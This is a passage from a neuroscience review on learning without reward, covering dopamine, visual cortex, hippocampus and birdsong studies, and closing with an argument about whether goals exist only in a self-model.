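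Greenstreet and colleagues manipulated dopamine in the tail of the striatum and found that dopamine there strengthened links between sounds and repeated actions. This suggests how the brain might form habits through repetition, though it doesn't show that every habit forms this way. It also fits Collins's evidence that people's slow learning process records which key they pressed, whether or not it was correct. The Transmitter reports that researchers have also found dopamine neurons in this region that respond to threats, so action errors may be only one of the signals there.

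Dopamine can thus support learning from reward in one part of the striatum and from repetition in another. Like Collins's slow process, learning from repetition resembles regularity extraction, but it can't find the right action by itself. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors could not learn which choice brought water. It needed reward prediction errors to favour the correct choice first, and then action prediction errors could make that choice more stable.

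## What changes in cortex and hippocampus without reward

Recordings from dopamine neurons can't show how much of the brain changes without reward. If input statistics drive most lasting change, as the weak regularity thesis holds, areas that represent sights and sounds should change about as much in an animal that only encounters them as in one that earns water by responding to them. Researchers had often seen neurons in visual cortex become more selective while an animal learned a visual task, and they usually attributed the change to the task. But an animal in training also sees the same pictures hundreds of times, so repeated exposure could explain the change too. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a second group that sees the same pictures without reward.

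### Mice in virtual corridors

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues made this comparison in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025). Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head fixed, facing screens that showed a 4-metre corridor. Photographs of natural textures covered the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in another, and the two corridors appeared in random order. The scene moved at a constant speed whenever the mouse ran fast enough, so all the mice had similar visual experience.

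Thirsty mice in the task group could get water in one of the two corridors, after a sound played at a random point. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation mainly in that corridor. Mice in the unrewarded group ran through the same corridors and heard the same sounds, but they weren't thirsty and never got water there. A third group, also unrewarded, ran through corridors with striped walls, to show the effect of running in virtual reality by itself.

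Before and after these two weeks, the researchers recorded from between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once. The recordings covered the primary visual cortex (V1), where most visual input first reaches the cortex, and the higher visual areas around it. For each neuron, they calculated how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / [(σ₁ + σ₂)/2]

Here μ is the neuron's average activity in a corridor and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much that activity varies. A neuron that averages 3 in the leaf corridor and 2 in the circle corridor, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, has a d′ of 0.5. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 or at most −0.3.

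In the medial areas, nearest the brain's midline, selective neurons became more common in both the task group and the unrewarded group, but not in the mice that had seen stripes. The table gives a p-value for the change in each region. This is the probability of a change at least that large if training had no effect.

| Group | V1 | Medial | Lateral | Anterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, 4 mice | 0.94 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
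| Unrewarded, 9 mice | 0.21 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Stripes, 3 mice | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Zhong and colleagues report no change in the lateral areas, and a change in the anterior areas only with reward. But the p-values for the lateral areas in the task group and the anterior areas in the unrewarded group are also below 0.05. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. With 12 tests, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and only the medial change in the unrewarded mice meets it. This change, which needs no reward, is therefore the best supported in the table, partly because the unrewarded group was the largest.

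The similarity between the two groups is harder to judge. The selectivity tests compare each group with its own earlier recordings or with mice new to the corridors, but they don't compare the two groups directly. The task group had only four mice, so reward could have moderately increased the medial change without the researchers detecting it.

A later stage of the experiment strengthens the case that these changes don't require reward. The researchers added a second leaf corridor, made from a different part of the same photograph, which never had water. Task mice licked there at first, then learned over about a week to stop. In the medial areas, neurons that distinguished the two leaf corridors were more common in these mice than in mice new to the corridors. The same was true of unrewarded mice, which had never received water in either corridor. When the task mice entered a third leaf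 corridor, they held back from licking. In both task and unrewarded mice, activity in the third corridor resembled activity in the second more than in the first.

The neurons responded to how the walls looked, not to position along the route. The order in which they fired in the first leaf corridor was unrelated to their order in the second, but their overall activity still differed between leaves and circles.

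"Unrewarded" here means without water. The researchers had removed the running wheels from the cages to encourage the mice to run longer during the experiment, so running may have been a reward in itself. But the mice could run equally in both corridors, so running couldn't have taught neurons to distinguish them, and the mice in the striped corridors also ran but didn't show the change. Running might still put the cortex in a state where exposure has more effect. The analysis covered only moments when the mice were running, and the experiment can't show whether a resting mouse would learn as much.

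One signal did depend on reward. In the anterior areas of task mice, some neurons became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water came. Their activity began rising several seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound, just as licking increased, so it wasn't simply a by-product of licking. In the second leaf corridor, their activity was higher on trials when the mouse licked, and it faded once the mouse had learned that the corridor had no water. These neurons became more common in the task mice (p = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded mice (p = 0.71).

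The weak regularity thesis fits this experiment's results in visual cortex well if "most" refers to neurons that distinguish one sight from another. The conclusion would be different if "most" referred to behavior, because only the task mice learned when to lick.

### Exposure before training

If exposure prepares the visual cortex, it should also make a later task easier to learn, as exploring a maze can. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 23 other mice. For ten days, 11 ran through textured corridors without reward, 7 ran through striped ones, and 5 had no exposure to the corridors. All the mice then spent five days learning which of two textured corridors had water. The first group had already seen both textures.

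These mice learned faster than the mice with no exposure, clearly so on the first two days (p = 0.005 and 0.006). By the fifth day, all three groups did well. Their advantage over the mice that had seen stripes is much less certain, because it was significant only on the second day (p = 0.035). If there were no real difference, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. The mice that had seen stripes also differed from those with no exposure on the first day (p = 0.008). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that time in virtual corridors helps than that seeing the particular textures does.

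The researchers didn't record from these mice's brains, so they couldn't check whether the animals with more selective neurons learned faster. They plausibly would, because once the visual cortex responds differently to leaves and circles, reward only has to connect one of those responses to licking.

Studies of pigeons suggest a similar division of labour. Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, review evidence that when pigeons learn to sort photographs for food, learning may change how later brain areas use visual signals rather than the visual areas themselves. In one experiment, each photograph had one correct key out of four, with two keys for one category of object and two for another. The birds first learned which pair of keys went with each category, although this earned food on only half the trials, and later learned the correct key for each photograph.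 They didn't learn from reward to see members of a category as alike, because here that tendency made them miss food. The tendency could come from earlier exposure or from the inherited design of the visual system.

### Evidence that reward changes sensory cortex

In other experiments, exposure alone changed V1 responses little or even weakened them. Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, showed mice a single grating (a striped pattern) for 15 minutes a day over five days. They tested the same V1 neurons before and after with gratings at four angles. Each group had nine mice.

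When the grating lined a virtual corridor where mice could earn water, more neurons became selective for its angle, and the neurons' average preferred angle moved about 14 degrees towards it. In mice that ran through the same corridor without water, the average moved less than half a degree, about the same as in mice that saw no grating during the five days. Other mice watched the grating drift across a single screen at a constant speed, also without reward. Afterwards, fewer of their neurons were selective for its angle, and the average had moved almost 6 degrees away from it.

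The enhancement didn't require the mice to learn a task. In one group, water came at random while the grating was on the screens, and neurons selective for that grating still increased relative to neurons selective for the one at right angles to it. Random water couldn't teach a mouse what to do, but it could have marked the whole situation as important or kept the mouse alert. In either case, reward would be controlling how much the cortex learns from its input.

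These results conflict less with those of Zhong and colleagues than they seem to. Henschke and colleagues recorded only from V1, where Zhong and colleagues also found no increase in the share of selective neurons without reward. Henschke and colleagues' mice saw one grating for a total of 75 minutes, while Zhong and colleagues' mice had about two weeks to tell apart two complex patterns. The remaining conflict is that reward increased the number of selective V1 neurons in one experiment but not in the other. Zhong and colleagues suggest that differences in the tasks or measurements might explain this.

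Dopamine can also redirect changes in the cortex. In 2001, Shaowen Bao, Vincent Chan and Michael Merzenich repeatedly played a tone to rats while stimulating the dopamine-rich ventral tegmental area. The part of the primary auditory cortex that responded to that tone grew, while the parts that responded to neighbouring frequencies shrank. The tone supplied the information about pitch, and the stimulation determined which of the sounds the rat heard would gain space in the cortex. The experiment does not show that the auditory cortex needs dopamine activity to learn.

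Reward may also affect the visual cortex in ways that a count of selective neurons would miss. *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex*, a 2026 reanalysis of the corridor recordings, describes the activity as the sum of a few patterns, each with a set of neurons, a time course within a trial and a strength on each trial. After training, it took 3 patterns on average to describe the activity in rewarded mice and about 4.2 in unrewarded mice. The largest patterns also distinguished leaves from circles in the rewarded mice, while only smaller ones did so strongly in the unrewarded mice. If this is right, exposure is enough for neurons to respond differently to the corridors, and reward makes that difference more prominent in the activity as a whole.

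But the reanalysis is weak evidence. It came out through a programme for early research projects, with no mention of peer review, and uses only three mice from each group. Its list of unrewarded mice also includes one animal's identifier twice. The difference in the number of patterns has a reported p-value of 0.028, but the reported effect size implies six observations per group, so each mouse was apparently counted twice, once for each of two time windows. With three independent animals per group, the test used could not produce a p-value below 0.1. The rewarded mice were also thirsty, and nobody measured their whisking, sniffing or alertness, as the paper acknowledges. A proper test would use all the available mice and treat each as one observation.

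### Swapping objects during an eye movement

Experimenters have changed the regularities monkeys encounter to test whether their neurons' responses change too. Nuo Li and James DiCarlo recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to particular objects largely regardless of where the objects appear. When the eyes move, a boat seen on the left usually appears in the centre within a fraction of a second, and the brain could use this to learn that both views show the same object.

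In an experiment published in 2008, they broke that regularity. An object appeared away from the centre of the monkey's gaze, and the monkey moved its eyes to it. At one chosen position, the researchers replaced the object with a different one during the eye movement. At another position, they left it alone. After an hour or more of swaps, neurons that had preferred one object to another, for example a boat to a cup, began to lose that preference at the swapped position but kept it at the other one.

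The monkeys received juice for looking, so the experiment wasn't free of reward. But they received it whether or not the object changed, so juice can't explain why neurons altered their responses at only one position. The order of the images determined how their responses changed. Reward might still have been necessary for any learning to occur.

Li and DiCarlo tested that possibility in 2012 by varying the size of the reward and whether it coincided with the images. The neurons changed at the same rate in each condition, even though the monkeys' task did not require them to use the objects. This largely answers the objection, although the monkeys were still working for juice, and varying a reward is a weaker test than removing it. Together, this experiment and the second leaf corridor are good evidence that visual areas can learn distinctions they could not have learned from reward.

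### Tone sequences and the hippocampus

Some regularities may be too complex for a single sensory area to learn. Ferrari and colleagues cite initial human evidence that the hippocampus, unlike early sensory cortex, can represent a sight predicted by a sound. But activity in a region doesn't prove that learning depends on it, and The Transmitter's *Hippocampus builds reputation as ‘general-purpose statistical learning machine’* reports that studies of hippocampal damage had given mixed results.

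Dammy Onih, Athena Akrami and colleagues tested this in mice in a preprint, *The hippocampus enables abstract structure learning without reward* (2026). Mice licked a spout for water when they heard a target noise. At random moments they also heard four tones in a fixed order, which did not predict the target or the water. People did a similar task, pressing a key when they heard the target. The researchers measured pupil size, which increases when something unexpected happens.

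After about 100 repetitions, the pupils of both mice and people widened when the tone sequence changed, and widened less when the new sequence was more like the old one. Some changes altered only the underlying rule. A mouse that had learned a rising sequence was less surprised by another rising sequence at a different pitch than by one that broke the pattern. So the animals had learned more than which tones were common.

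The researchers then silenced dorsal CA1, part of the mouse hippocampus, in two experiments described in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Finding patterns in the noise* (2026). In the first, they used a drug, and the mice showed less surprise at changes, but this could mean only that they couldn't recall the sequence or react to it. In the second, the researchers used light to switch the region off briefly while the mice were first hearing the sequence. When the sequence later changed, the mice's pupils did not respond, which is better evidence that the region is necessary for learning. The mice could still detect the target, and their alertness seemed normal.

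Recordings from the same region showed how the learning might work. At first, each tone produced its own pattern of activity. With experience, the patterns for the four tones became more alike, as if the hippocampus had grouped the tones. The patterns for sequences that followed the same rule at different pitches also became more alike.

Ferrari and colleagues, who include Akrami, cite this as learning "in the absence of reward or task". The tone sequence had no reward or task attached to it, but the mice were working for water throughout. Because the tones came at random times, the water could not have taught the mice their order, though it may have kept them listening. The experiment also does not rule out a role for dopamine, which helps rats learn about neutral cues. Researchers could test whether this learning needs a rewarded task by playing the sequences to mice that are not thirsty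 and have nothing to do.

Other evidence suggests that the hippocampus helps link neutral events. Pinho and colleagues (2025) conclude that certain neurons in the dorsal hippocampus of mice are crucial for forming incidental associations between lights and sounds, the kind of learning that sensory preconditioning tests. *Direct brain recordings reveal implicit encoding of structure in random auditory streams* reports that, as people listened passively to tones, the hippocampus contributed most to tracking how likely one tone was to follow another. An earlier study with syllables had instead found that auditory cortex encoded such probabilities, while the hippocampus encoded the identity of whole sequences.

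The mixed results from patients may depend on which part of the hippocampus is damaged. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* describes a patient with damage to the dentate gyrus who could still learn statistical regularities. In that paper's theory, a direct pathway into CA1 gradually extracts what experiences have in common, while a longer pathway through the dentate gyrus keeps individual memories apart. The mouse result fits this theory. However, Akrami told The Transmitter that it is still unclear whether the hippocampus learns statistical structure in general or only the order of events in time, because nearly all the sounds and sights in such experiments unfold as sequences.

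### Comparing the cortex with artificial networks

Researchers have also tried to infer what the visual cortex learns to do from the responses it ends up with. They train artificial neural networks on different learning objectives and ask which network responds most like the brain. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, did this for mice in four steps:

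1. They trained networks with various objectives. Some learned to name the category of each photograph from labels that people had supplied. Others learned without labels, for instance by responding similarly to altered copies of one photograph and differently to other photographs.
2. They took recordings of mouse neurons responding to 118 natural scenes and showed the networks the same scenes.
3. Using half the scenes, they found the weighted sum of a network's responses that best matched each neuron.
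4. They used those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the other half, and corrected the score for noise in the recordings.

| Network | Objective | Image size in pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small networks | None (untrained) | 64 × 64 | 33–34% |
| AlexNet | Naming categories | 64 × 64 | 37% |
| AlexNet | Telling individual photographs apart | 64 × 64 | 41% |
| VGG16 | Naming categories | 64 × 64 | 33% |
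| VGG16 | Naming categories | 224 × 224 | 26% |

The network that learned without labels fitted the mouse data best. Nayebi and colleagues took this as evidence that the mouse visual system builds a general-purpose description of what it sees. Earlier work on primates had found that networks trained with and without labels fitted about equally well.

More recent work on people doesn't favour a single objective. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, built an 11-layer network in which each layer learned the combinations of its inputs that vary most, much as a neuron following Oja's rule does. This requires no labels, reward or backpropagation. After only 1,000 photographs, the network predicted activity in people's higher visual cortex much better than an untrained copy did. A second stage of training, with labels, further improved the later layers'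 predictions. With 1,000 photographs, the two-stage network also did better than one trained only with labels, but with 10,000 the two were about equal.

Passi and colleagues conclude that learning from input statistics may help explain how brains learn from so little experience. Their result also weakens O'Reilly's argument that rules based on local statistics can't train a deep network, but only somewhat, because they built in the network's basic edge detectors. The result doesn't show that people's visual cortex receives labels. Labels are one way to make this network's later layers sensitive to categories, and a brain could do the same in another way.

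A good fit is weak evidence about an objective, partly because different objectives can produce the same knowledge. A network needs to detect edges, textures and shapes both to name a leaf and to tell one photograph of leaves from another. The weighted sums in step 3 also allow different networks to fit equally well. Suppose a neuron's response is a + b, where a and b are two features of a picture. A network with one unit for a and another for b predicts the neuron perfectly, and so does a network with units for a + b and a − b.

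Details unrelated to a network's objective can affect its fit to the brain more than the objective does. In the mouse comparison, changing AlexNet's objective changed its score by 4 points, while changing the size of the images given to VGG16 changed its score by 7. The untrained networks already reached about four-fifths of the best score, so much of the fit came from the design of the networks and the fitting procedure. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks with scans of people's brains and similarly found that networks with very different designs and objectives often fitted about equally well. The pictures used for training made the most consistent difference.

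The comparison with mice also omits the most important alternative here, since none of the networks that Nayebi and colleagues compared with the recordings was trained to earn reward. Mice never receive category labels, so a network trained without them is more realistic, but outperforming a label-trained network doesn't show that it would outperform one trained on reward. Even a comparison that included reward would not settle how the responses arose, because the recordings came from adult animals, and evolution, early exposure and reward could all have contributed.

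Researchers could learn more by comparing how responses in networks and mice change during learning instead of their final responses. They could train some networks on prediction and others on reward, using the same series of corridors that the mice saw, and record from mice every few days. They could then test how well each network predicts which neurons become selective, in what order, and whether they do so without the water reward.

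## Birdsong and spontaneous behaviour

In most laboratory tasks, an experimenter decides what counts as success and rewards it. A young male zebra finch learns to sing with no experimenter to judge or reward him. He listens to an adult male, then practises thousands of times. Song learning shows how regularity extraction and trial and error can work together, and raises the question of what replaces the reward.

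### How a zebra finch learns to sing

Only male zebra finches sing. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, give a timeline with roughly these stages:

1. The young bird hears an adult tutor, usually his father, and has typically memorised the song by 35 days after hatching.
2. From about day 30 to day 40, he babbles.
3. From about day 40 to day 90, he sings recognisable syllables. Their sound and order vary a great deal at first, then gradually come closer to the tutor's.
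4. At about day 90, the song settles into a stable form.

The first stage is regularity extraction, because the bird listens and learns which sounds follow one another. Babbling and practice are trial and error, because he keeps the versions that come closer to the song he remembers. The two kinds of learning also depend on different connections in the brain. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* describes experiments in which cutting one input to HVC, an area that controls song, disrupted copying only in birds that had not yet learned the tutor's song.

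A bird therefore learns its standard of success from its tutor, so the same syllable can be right for one bird and wrong for another. But inheritance limits what a bird will copy. In 2016, Makoto Araki and colleagues reported that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches copied their foster parents' syllables but kept the timing of zebra finch song.

Reward may also influence the first stage. In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches* (2023), Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues let young males press keys to hear either their father or a familiar neighbour, while keeping exposure to the two songs balanced. On average, the birds preferred their father's song. Such a preference could make a bird listen more closely, but like an infant's pleasure in new syllables, it provides no information about which note comes next.

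### How a memory could become a standard

To use the memory, the bird's brain has to compare it with what he is singing. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, a preprint, built a model in which memorising the song also creates the means of comparison:

1. While the young bird listens, neurons in his auditory areas receive the tutor's song together with timing signals from HVC.
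2. Synapses change until inhibition cancels the sound expected at each moment. If the tutor's song excites a neuron at a strength of 0.8, for example, the inhibition grows to about 0.8 too.
3. When the bird later sings, the same timing signals bring the same inhibition. A correct note leaves almost no activity, while a wrong note leaves some.
4. That remaining activity serves as an error signal, which a trial-and-error learner can use to improve the song.

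The first two steps use no reward. In simulations, the resulting error signal was good enough to train a simple reinforcement learner to copy recordings of adult song. The model shows that extracting a regularity can provide the standard for judging attempts in trial-and-error learning, but it doesn't show that birds learn this way. It assumes that HVC already provides timing signals while the young bird is listening, and Gong and colleagues used recordings from adults to choose between versions of the model.

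### Distorted syllables

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), tested whether dopamine neurons respond to such errors. They recorded from 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 26 singing finches. They played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over one syllable, so that the bird seemed to hear himself make a mistake. They did this on a randomly chosen set of slightly under half of the times he sang that syllable.

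Seventeen of the 125 neurons responded to the distortion. Their firing fell by 75% on average, beginning about 58 milliseconds after the sound. When the syllable was not distorted, their firing rose by 77% at the moment the distortion would have occurred. The researchers had identified 14 of the 125 neurons as projecting to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia devoted to song, and 13 of those 14 responded to the distortion.

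The increase depended on what the bird had reason to expect. In ten birds, Gadagkar and colleagues distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20% of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the average is 0.51 for the first syllable and 0.8 for the second, so a clean rendition is better than expected by 0.49 and 0.2 respectively. Firing rose by 67% and 22%, close to that ratio. The dips don't fit as well, because they were about the same for both syllables when they should have been deeper for the one that was usually clean.

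The neurons seem to respond to how well the bird is singing, not to how good a sound is in itself. When the researchers played recordings to birds that weren't singing, the same neurons responded no differently to distorted and clean song. This suggests that their response during singing wasn't simply due to the distorting sound being unpleasant.

### Dopamine during practice

Correcting artificial errors as an adult is very different from learning a song as a juvenile, so Kasdin and colleagues followed six young males from day 61 to day 100, using a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in Area X. They took 124 acoustic measurements of every rendition of 25 syllables and used them to calculate its distance from the bird's own adult version. They counted a rendition as good if it was closer to that version than the previous 11 were on average.

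Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. A given attempt produced less dopamine if the bird had recently been singing well. A prediction error must depend on earlier renditions in this way, whereas a simple measure of mismatch would depend only on the current one. Within blocks of 150 renditions, Kasdin and colleagues also identified the change in sound most closely associated with higher dopamine, and the song moved in that direction over the next few hundred renditions.

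Defining good renditions as those closer to the bird's own adult song weakens the first result. Suppose dopamine happened to rise for high notes, and the bird repeated whatever came with dopamine. His adult song would be high, so his early high notes would count as good even though nothing had compared them with the tutor's song. A further analysis partly answers this objection. When a juvenile was adding a feature of the tutor's syllable to his own, renditions with that feature came with more dopamine than renditions without it.

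Qi, Schreiner and colleagues also found, in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (2025), that dopamine followed the quality of each rendition in juveniles. According to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice* (2025), dopamine increased whenever a bird practised, even if he sang badly, and increased more when he sang well for his age. Kasdin and colleagues had subtracted this general rise before comparing renditions. The rise might motivate a bird to practise, while the smaller differences between renditions teach him what to sing.

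### Which evidence is causal

Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings don't show that dopamine causes song learning. Qi and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since they found that juveniles need both dopamine and acetylcholine signalling to learn. The birds made less progress when drugs blocked either signal in the basal ganglia, though Richard Mooney, who led the work with John Pearson, told Duke Today that they still sang a lot. Memory and practice are therefore not enough for song learning. However, because the drugs act for hours, these experiments can't show that brief changes in dopamine after single syllables cause the learning.

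Most experiments with better timing used adult birds. When researchers stimulated dopamine fibres in Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, he began to sing it higher. *Social context affects sequence modification learning in birdsong* summarises this work as showing that dopamine signals are necessary and sufficient for learning to change pitch.

Other interventions show which parts of the circuit matter. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) found that birds learned poorly after damage to an area that receives input from the auditory cortex and projects to the dopamine neurons. Neurons in this area respond to distorted sound only while a bird is singing, so the area could carry the result of the comparison. In *A synaptic locus of song learning*, Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues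 (2026) identified the synapses between cortex and basal ganglia that drive rapid changes in juvenile song. Briefly increasing activity in the basal ganglia temporarily sped up learning and left a lasting change in the song.

Dopamine may also help keep a song stable after the bird has learned it. The preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026) reports that in five juveniles the dopamine peak moved from the end of the song's repeated phrase towards its beginning, much as a temporal-difference error moves from a reward to an earlier cue. Xiao and Roberts then suppressed dopamine release for 100 milliseconds at a time in 17 adults. Song deteriorated in 7 of the 10 birds whose dopamine was suppressed near the start or end of the phrase, but in only 1 of the 7 whose dopamine was suppressed in the middle. The reported p-value of 0.036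 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives almost exactly 0.05, so the importance of timing needs to be confirmed in more birds.

### Mice in an empty arena

Unlike a finch with a song to copy, a mouse wandering around an empty arena has no obvious standard to meet. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 mice in the dark while measuring dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum. Software divided the mice's behaviour into 37 common movements, such as rearing or turning, which typically lasted 0.4 seconds.

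Dopamine rose briefly during nearly every movement, by about as much as when a mouse found an unexpected chocolate chip. The size of the rise didn't indicate which movement the mouse was making. But when a movement came with an unusually large rise, the mouse made that movement more often over the next several minutes, and its choice of movements became less predictable for a few seconds.

To test cause and effect, Markowitz and colleagues had the software recognise a chosen movement as the mouse made it and immediately stimulate dopamine fibres. This released about as much dopamine as the brain does naturally. They did this for six movements in each mouse. The mice made the chosen movements more often, and continued to do so in later sessions without stimulation. When the researchers stimulated only the fastest versions of a movement, the mice began making it faster. The stimulation did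 not make the mice move at the time, so the later increase was due to learning.

However, only some of the mice learned. Those whose ordinary behaviour followed their natural dopamine most closely tended to learn more from the stimulation (r = 0.51), which suggests that natural and artificial dopamine work similarly. The stimulation shows that a burst of natural size can reinforce a movement, but it does not show that spontaneous behaviour needs natural bursts to take its usual form. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a review, cites the experiment as strong support for reinforcement without overt reward.

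Markowitz and colleagues also built a model that treats dopamine as the reward and learns to maximize it, and its sequences of movements resembled those of the mice. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because if mice repeat whatever comes with dopamine, a model that maximizes dopamine will behave like them regardless of what the dopamine signals.

It is still unknown what the dopamine fluctuations signal. The researchers suggest that they could carry out a plan made elsewhere in the brain, or register that a movement was unexpected, like the action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum. They could also reflect surprising sights and smells the mouse encountered. The researchers found no sign that dopamine tracked how well the mouse performed a movement, although it does track performance in finches. The fluctuations could also be random and the brain could treat them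 as reward, but this wouldn't explain why the mice's behaviour changed in a characteristic way over a session.

### Internal reward or a match

Researchers who describe song learning as reinforcement say that the bird rewards himself. In their account, his brain scores each attempt against the song he remembers, and dopamine strengthens whatever he just did if the score was better than expected. Alternatively, the bird may only be reducing the difference between the song he hears himself sing and the one he remembers, in which case "reward" is just another name for a close match. As with reward and expectation in general, both accounts fit a bird whose song improves, so telling them apart requires something else about which they make different predictions.

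A full comparison would give the bird more information about a mistake than a score would. If his note is 20 hertz too low, the comparison would show that he should raise it. With only a score, he would know that the note was poor but would have to try others to find a better one. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* draws a similar distinction between correcting errors and learning by reinforcement. It reports that Bengalese finches with depleted dopamine were worse at adapting to artificial errors in what they heard. Showing that learning depends on dopamine therefore doesn't establish which process is at work.

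To test whether a juvenile learns from a score or corrects differences directly, researchers could stimulate dopamine whenever he sings a syllable less like his tutor's. His song should move away from the tutor's if he learns from a score, and keep approaching it if he corrects differences directly. The adult experiments on pitch come close to this test, and they favour a score, because birds moved their pitch in whichever direction brought dopamine. But adults already have a stable song, and no one has yet reported the test in juveniles.

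Even if birds learn from a score, it may not be a reward in the ordinary sense. Meehl required that a reward identified in one situation should strengthen other behaviour too. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg, 2018) tested this with a burst of noise and a flash of strobe light, each lasting 75 milliseconds. In some tests a bird triggered them by landing on a particular perch, and in others by singing a syllable at a low pitch.

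| Stimulus | Set off by landing on a perch | Set off by singing a low note |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Birds spent 86% of their time on that perch | Pitch rose by 8.8 hertz a day |
| Strobe | Birds spent 74% of their time on the other perch | No reliable change (0.2 hertz a day) |

The noise drove birds away from a note but attracted them to a perch, so it was neither good nor bad for the animal as a whole. This counts against a single reward that trains everything a bird does, but is compatible with a score that trains only song. Murdoch and colleagues propose that the brain sends separate teaching signals to separate circuits.

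The experiment is a less direct test of whether a good match is rewarding, because noise on a perch isn't a mistake in a song. But the noise repeated about twice a second for as long as the bird stayed, so it must have spoiled many of the songs he sang there, and birds preferred the noisy perch even while singing. Either spoiled songs didn't bother them enough to make them move, or the noise attracted them more than the spoiled songs put them off. An experimenter could find out which by playing equal amounts of noise at two perches, timed to fall on the bird's syllables at one and in the silences between songs at the other. If birds moved to the second perch to sing, a good match would be something they work for, which would justify the term "internal reward". If they showed no preference but still changed their syllables to avoid the noise, the match would be only a teaching signal for song.

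## The claim that only a learned self has goals

A young finch can correct his singing against a song he remembers, but he can't tell anyone that he wants to sing like his father. People can say such things about themselves, and one argument holds that goals exist only in descriptions of this kind. It runs as follows:

1. Learning rules change connections in response to signals, and no rule represents an aim.
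2. One of the regularities a brain learns is how its own body behaves.
3. The most compact model of that behaviour is an agent that wants things.
4. Someone who says "I want coffee" is using this model to describe themselves.
5. The wanting therefore belongs to the modelled agent, and the brain beneath it has no goals.

Part of the argument's appeal is that a model of a person doesn't need a homunculus, a little person in the head who receives the brain's input and gives its orders. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that the little person would need another one inside to explain how it perceives and acts.

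### Testing the steps

The first step is true of the rules as equations, but it leaves out learning objectives, which are goals the learner need not represent. Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes Reece Keller's virtual zebrafish, which learned from a single objective, without neural data. It reproduced the behaviour of real zebrafish and predicted activity across their brains. This doesn't show that a zebrafish represents the objective.

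A learning rule that represents no aim can also produce something that does. The rule for learning transitions contains no maze, but a rat that learns by it can form a map of one. No rule for changing synapses includes food, but in devaluation experiments a rat's representation of the outcome controls its lever pressing. The argument moves from a first step about learning rules to a conclusion about everything those rules produce.

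The second step is plausible, because an animal's movements change the input its brain receives. But a brain doesn't need to model an agent with desires to learn how the scene shifts when the head turns.

In *The Active Self*, part of a series on intuitive self-models that he revised in 2026, Byrnes suggests how the idea of such an agent could arise. A rock soon stops surprising anyone who handles it, and people stop attending to the specks in television static. But a live mouse keeps surprising people and holds their attention. Byrnes thinks the cortex forms a concept of things that are unpredictable by nature. It adds the concept of wanting when it can predict the outcome of something's movements better than the movements themselves. For example, someone watching a friend drink coffee can predict the sip but not exactly how the friend's arm will move.

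In Byrnes's account, toddlers learn this concept by watching people and animals, then apply it to their own minds. An appealing idea sets off planning, and the child can predict the plan's result better than its steps. The child's brain explains this by modelling an inner agent that wants the result. Byrnes calls this agent the Active Self.

The model is compact because it leaves out the details of movement. Suppose a woman leaves her desk five times, takes five different routes, and reaches the coffee machine each time. "She wants coffee" describes all five trips and lets us predict that she will find a sixth route if someone locks a door. But this works only because her behaviour does converge on coffee, and something in her brain must make it do so. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* quotes a similar point from Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who wrote that everyone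 thinks of themselves as having a homunculus, and that it would be surprising if this illusion didn't somehow reflect how the brain is organised.

Convergence alone doesn't show which mechanism is at work, since an insect leg that learns to stay out of salt water also reaches a predictable result. The compact model could be useful whether or not the brain represents the outcome.

The third step also assumes that the brain learns regularities first and derives wants from them later. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* proposes instead that a learner's picture of how things are and its sense of what is desirable develop together from its goal. If so, goals would already shape the regularities from which the brain is supposed to build its self-model.

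The fourth step is true of stated aims, because nobody can say "I want coffee" without some concept of themselves. But saying "I have a fever" also requires that concept, and the fever doesn't exist only in the self-model. The last step therefore doesn't follow without a further premise, that wanting, unlike having a fever, consists in being modelled as wanting.

### Three versions of the claim

The argument can support three claims of very different strength. The reporting claim is that people can report their goals only through a self-model. The control claim is that an outcome the brain represents begins to guide behaviour only when the self-model includes it as something "I" want. The exclusive claim is that goals exist only in a self-model.

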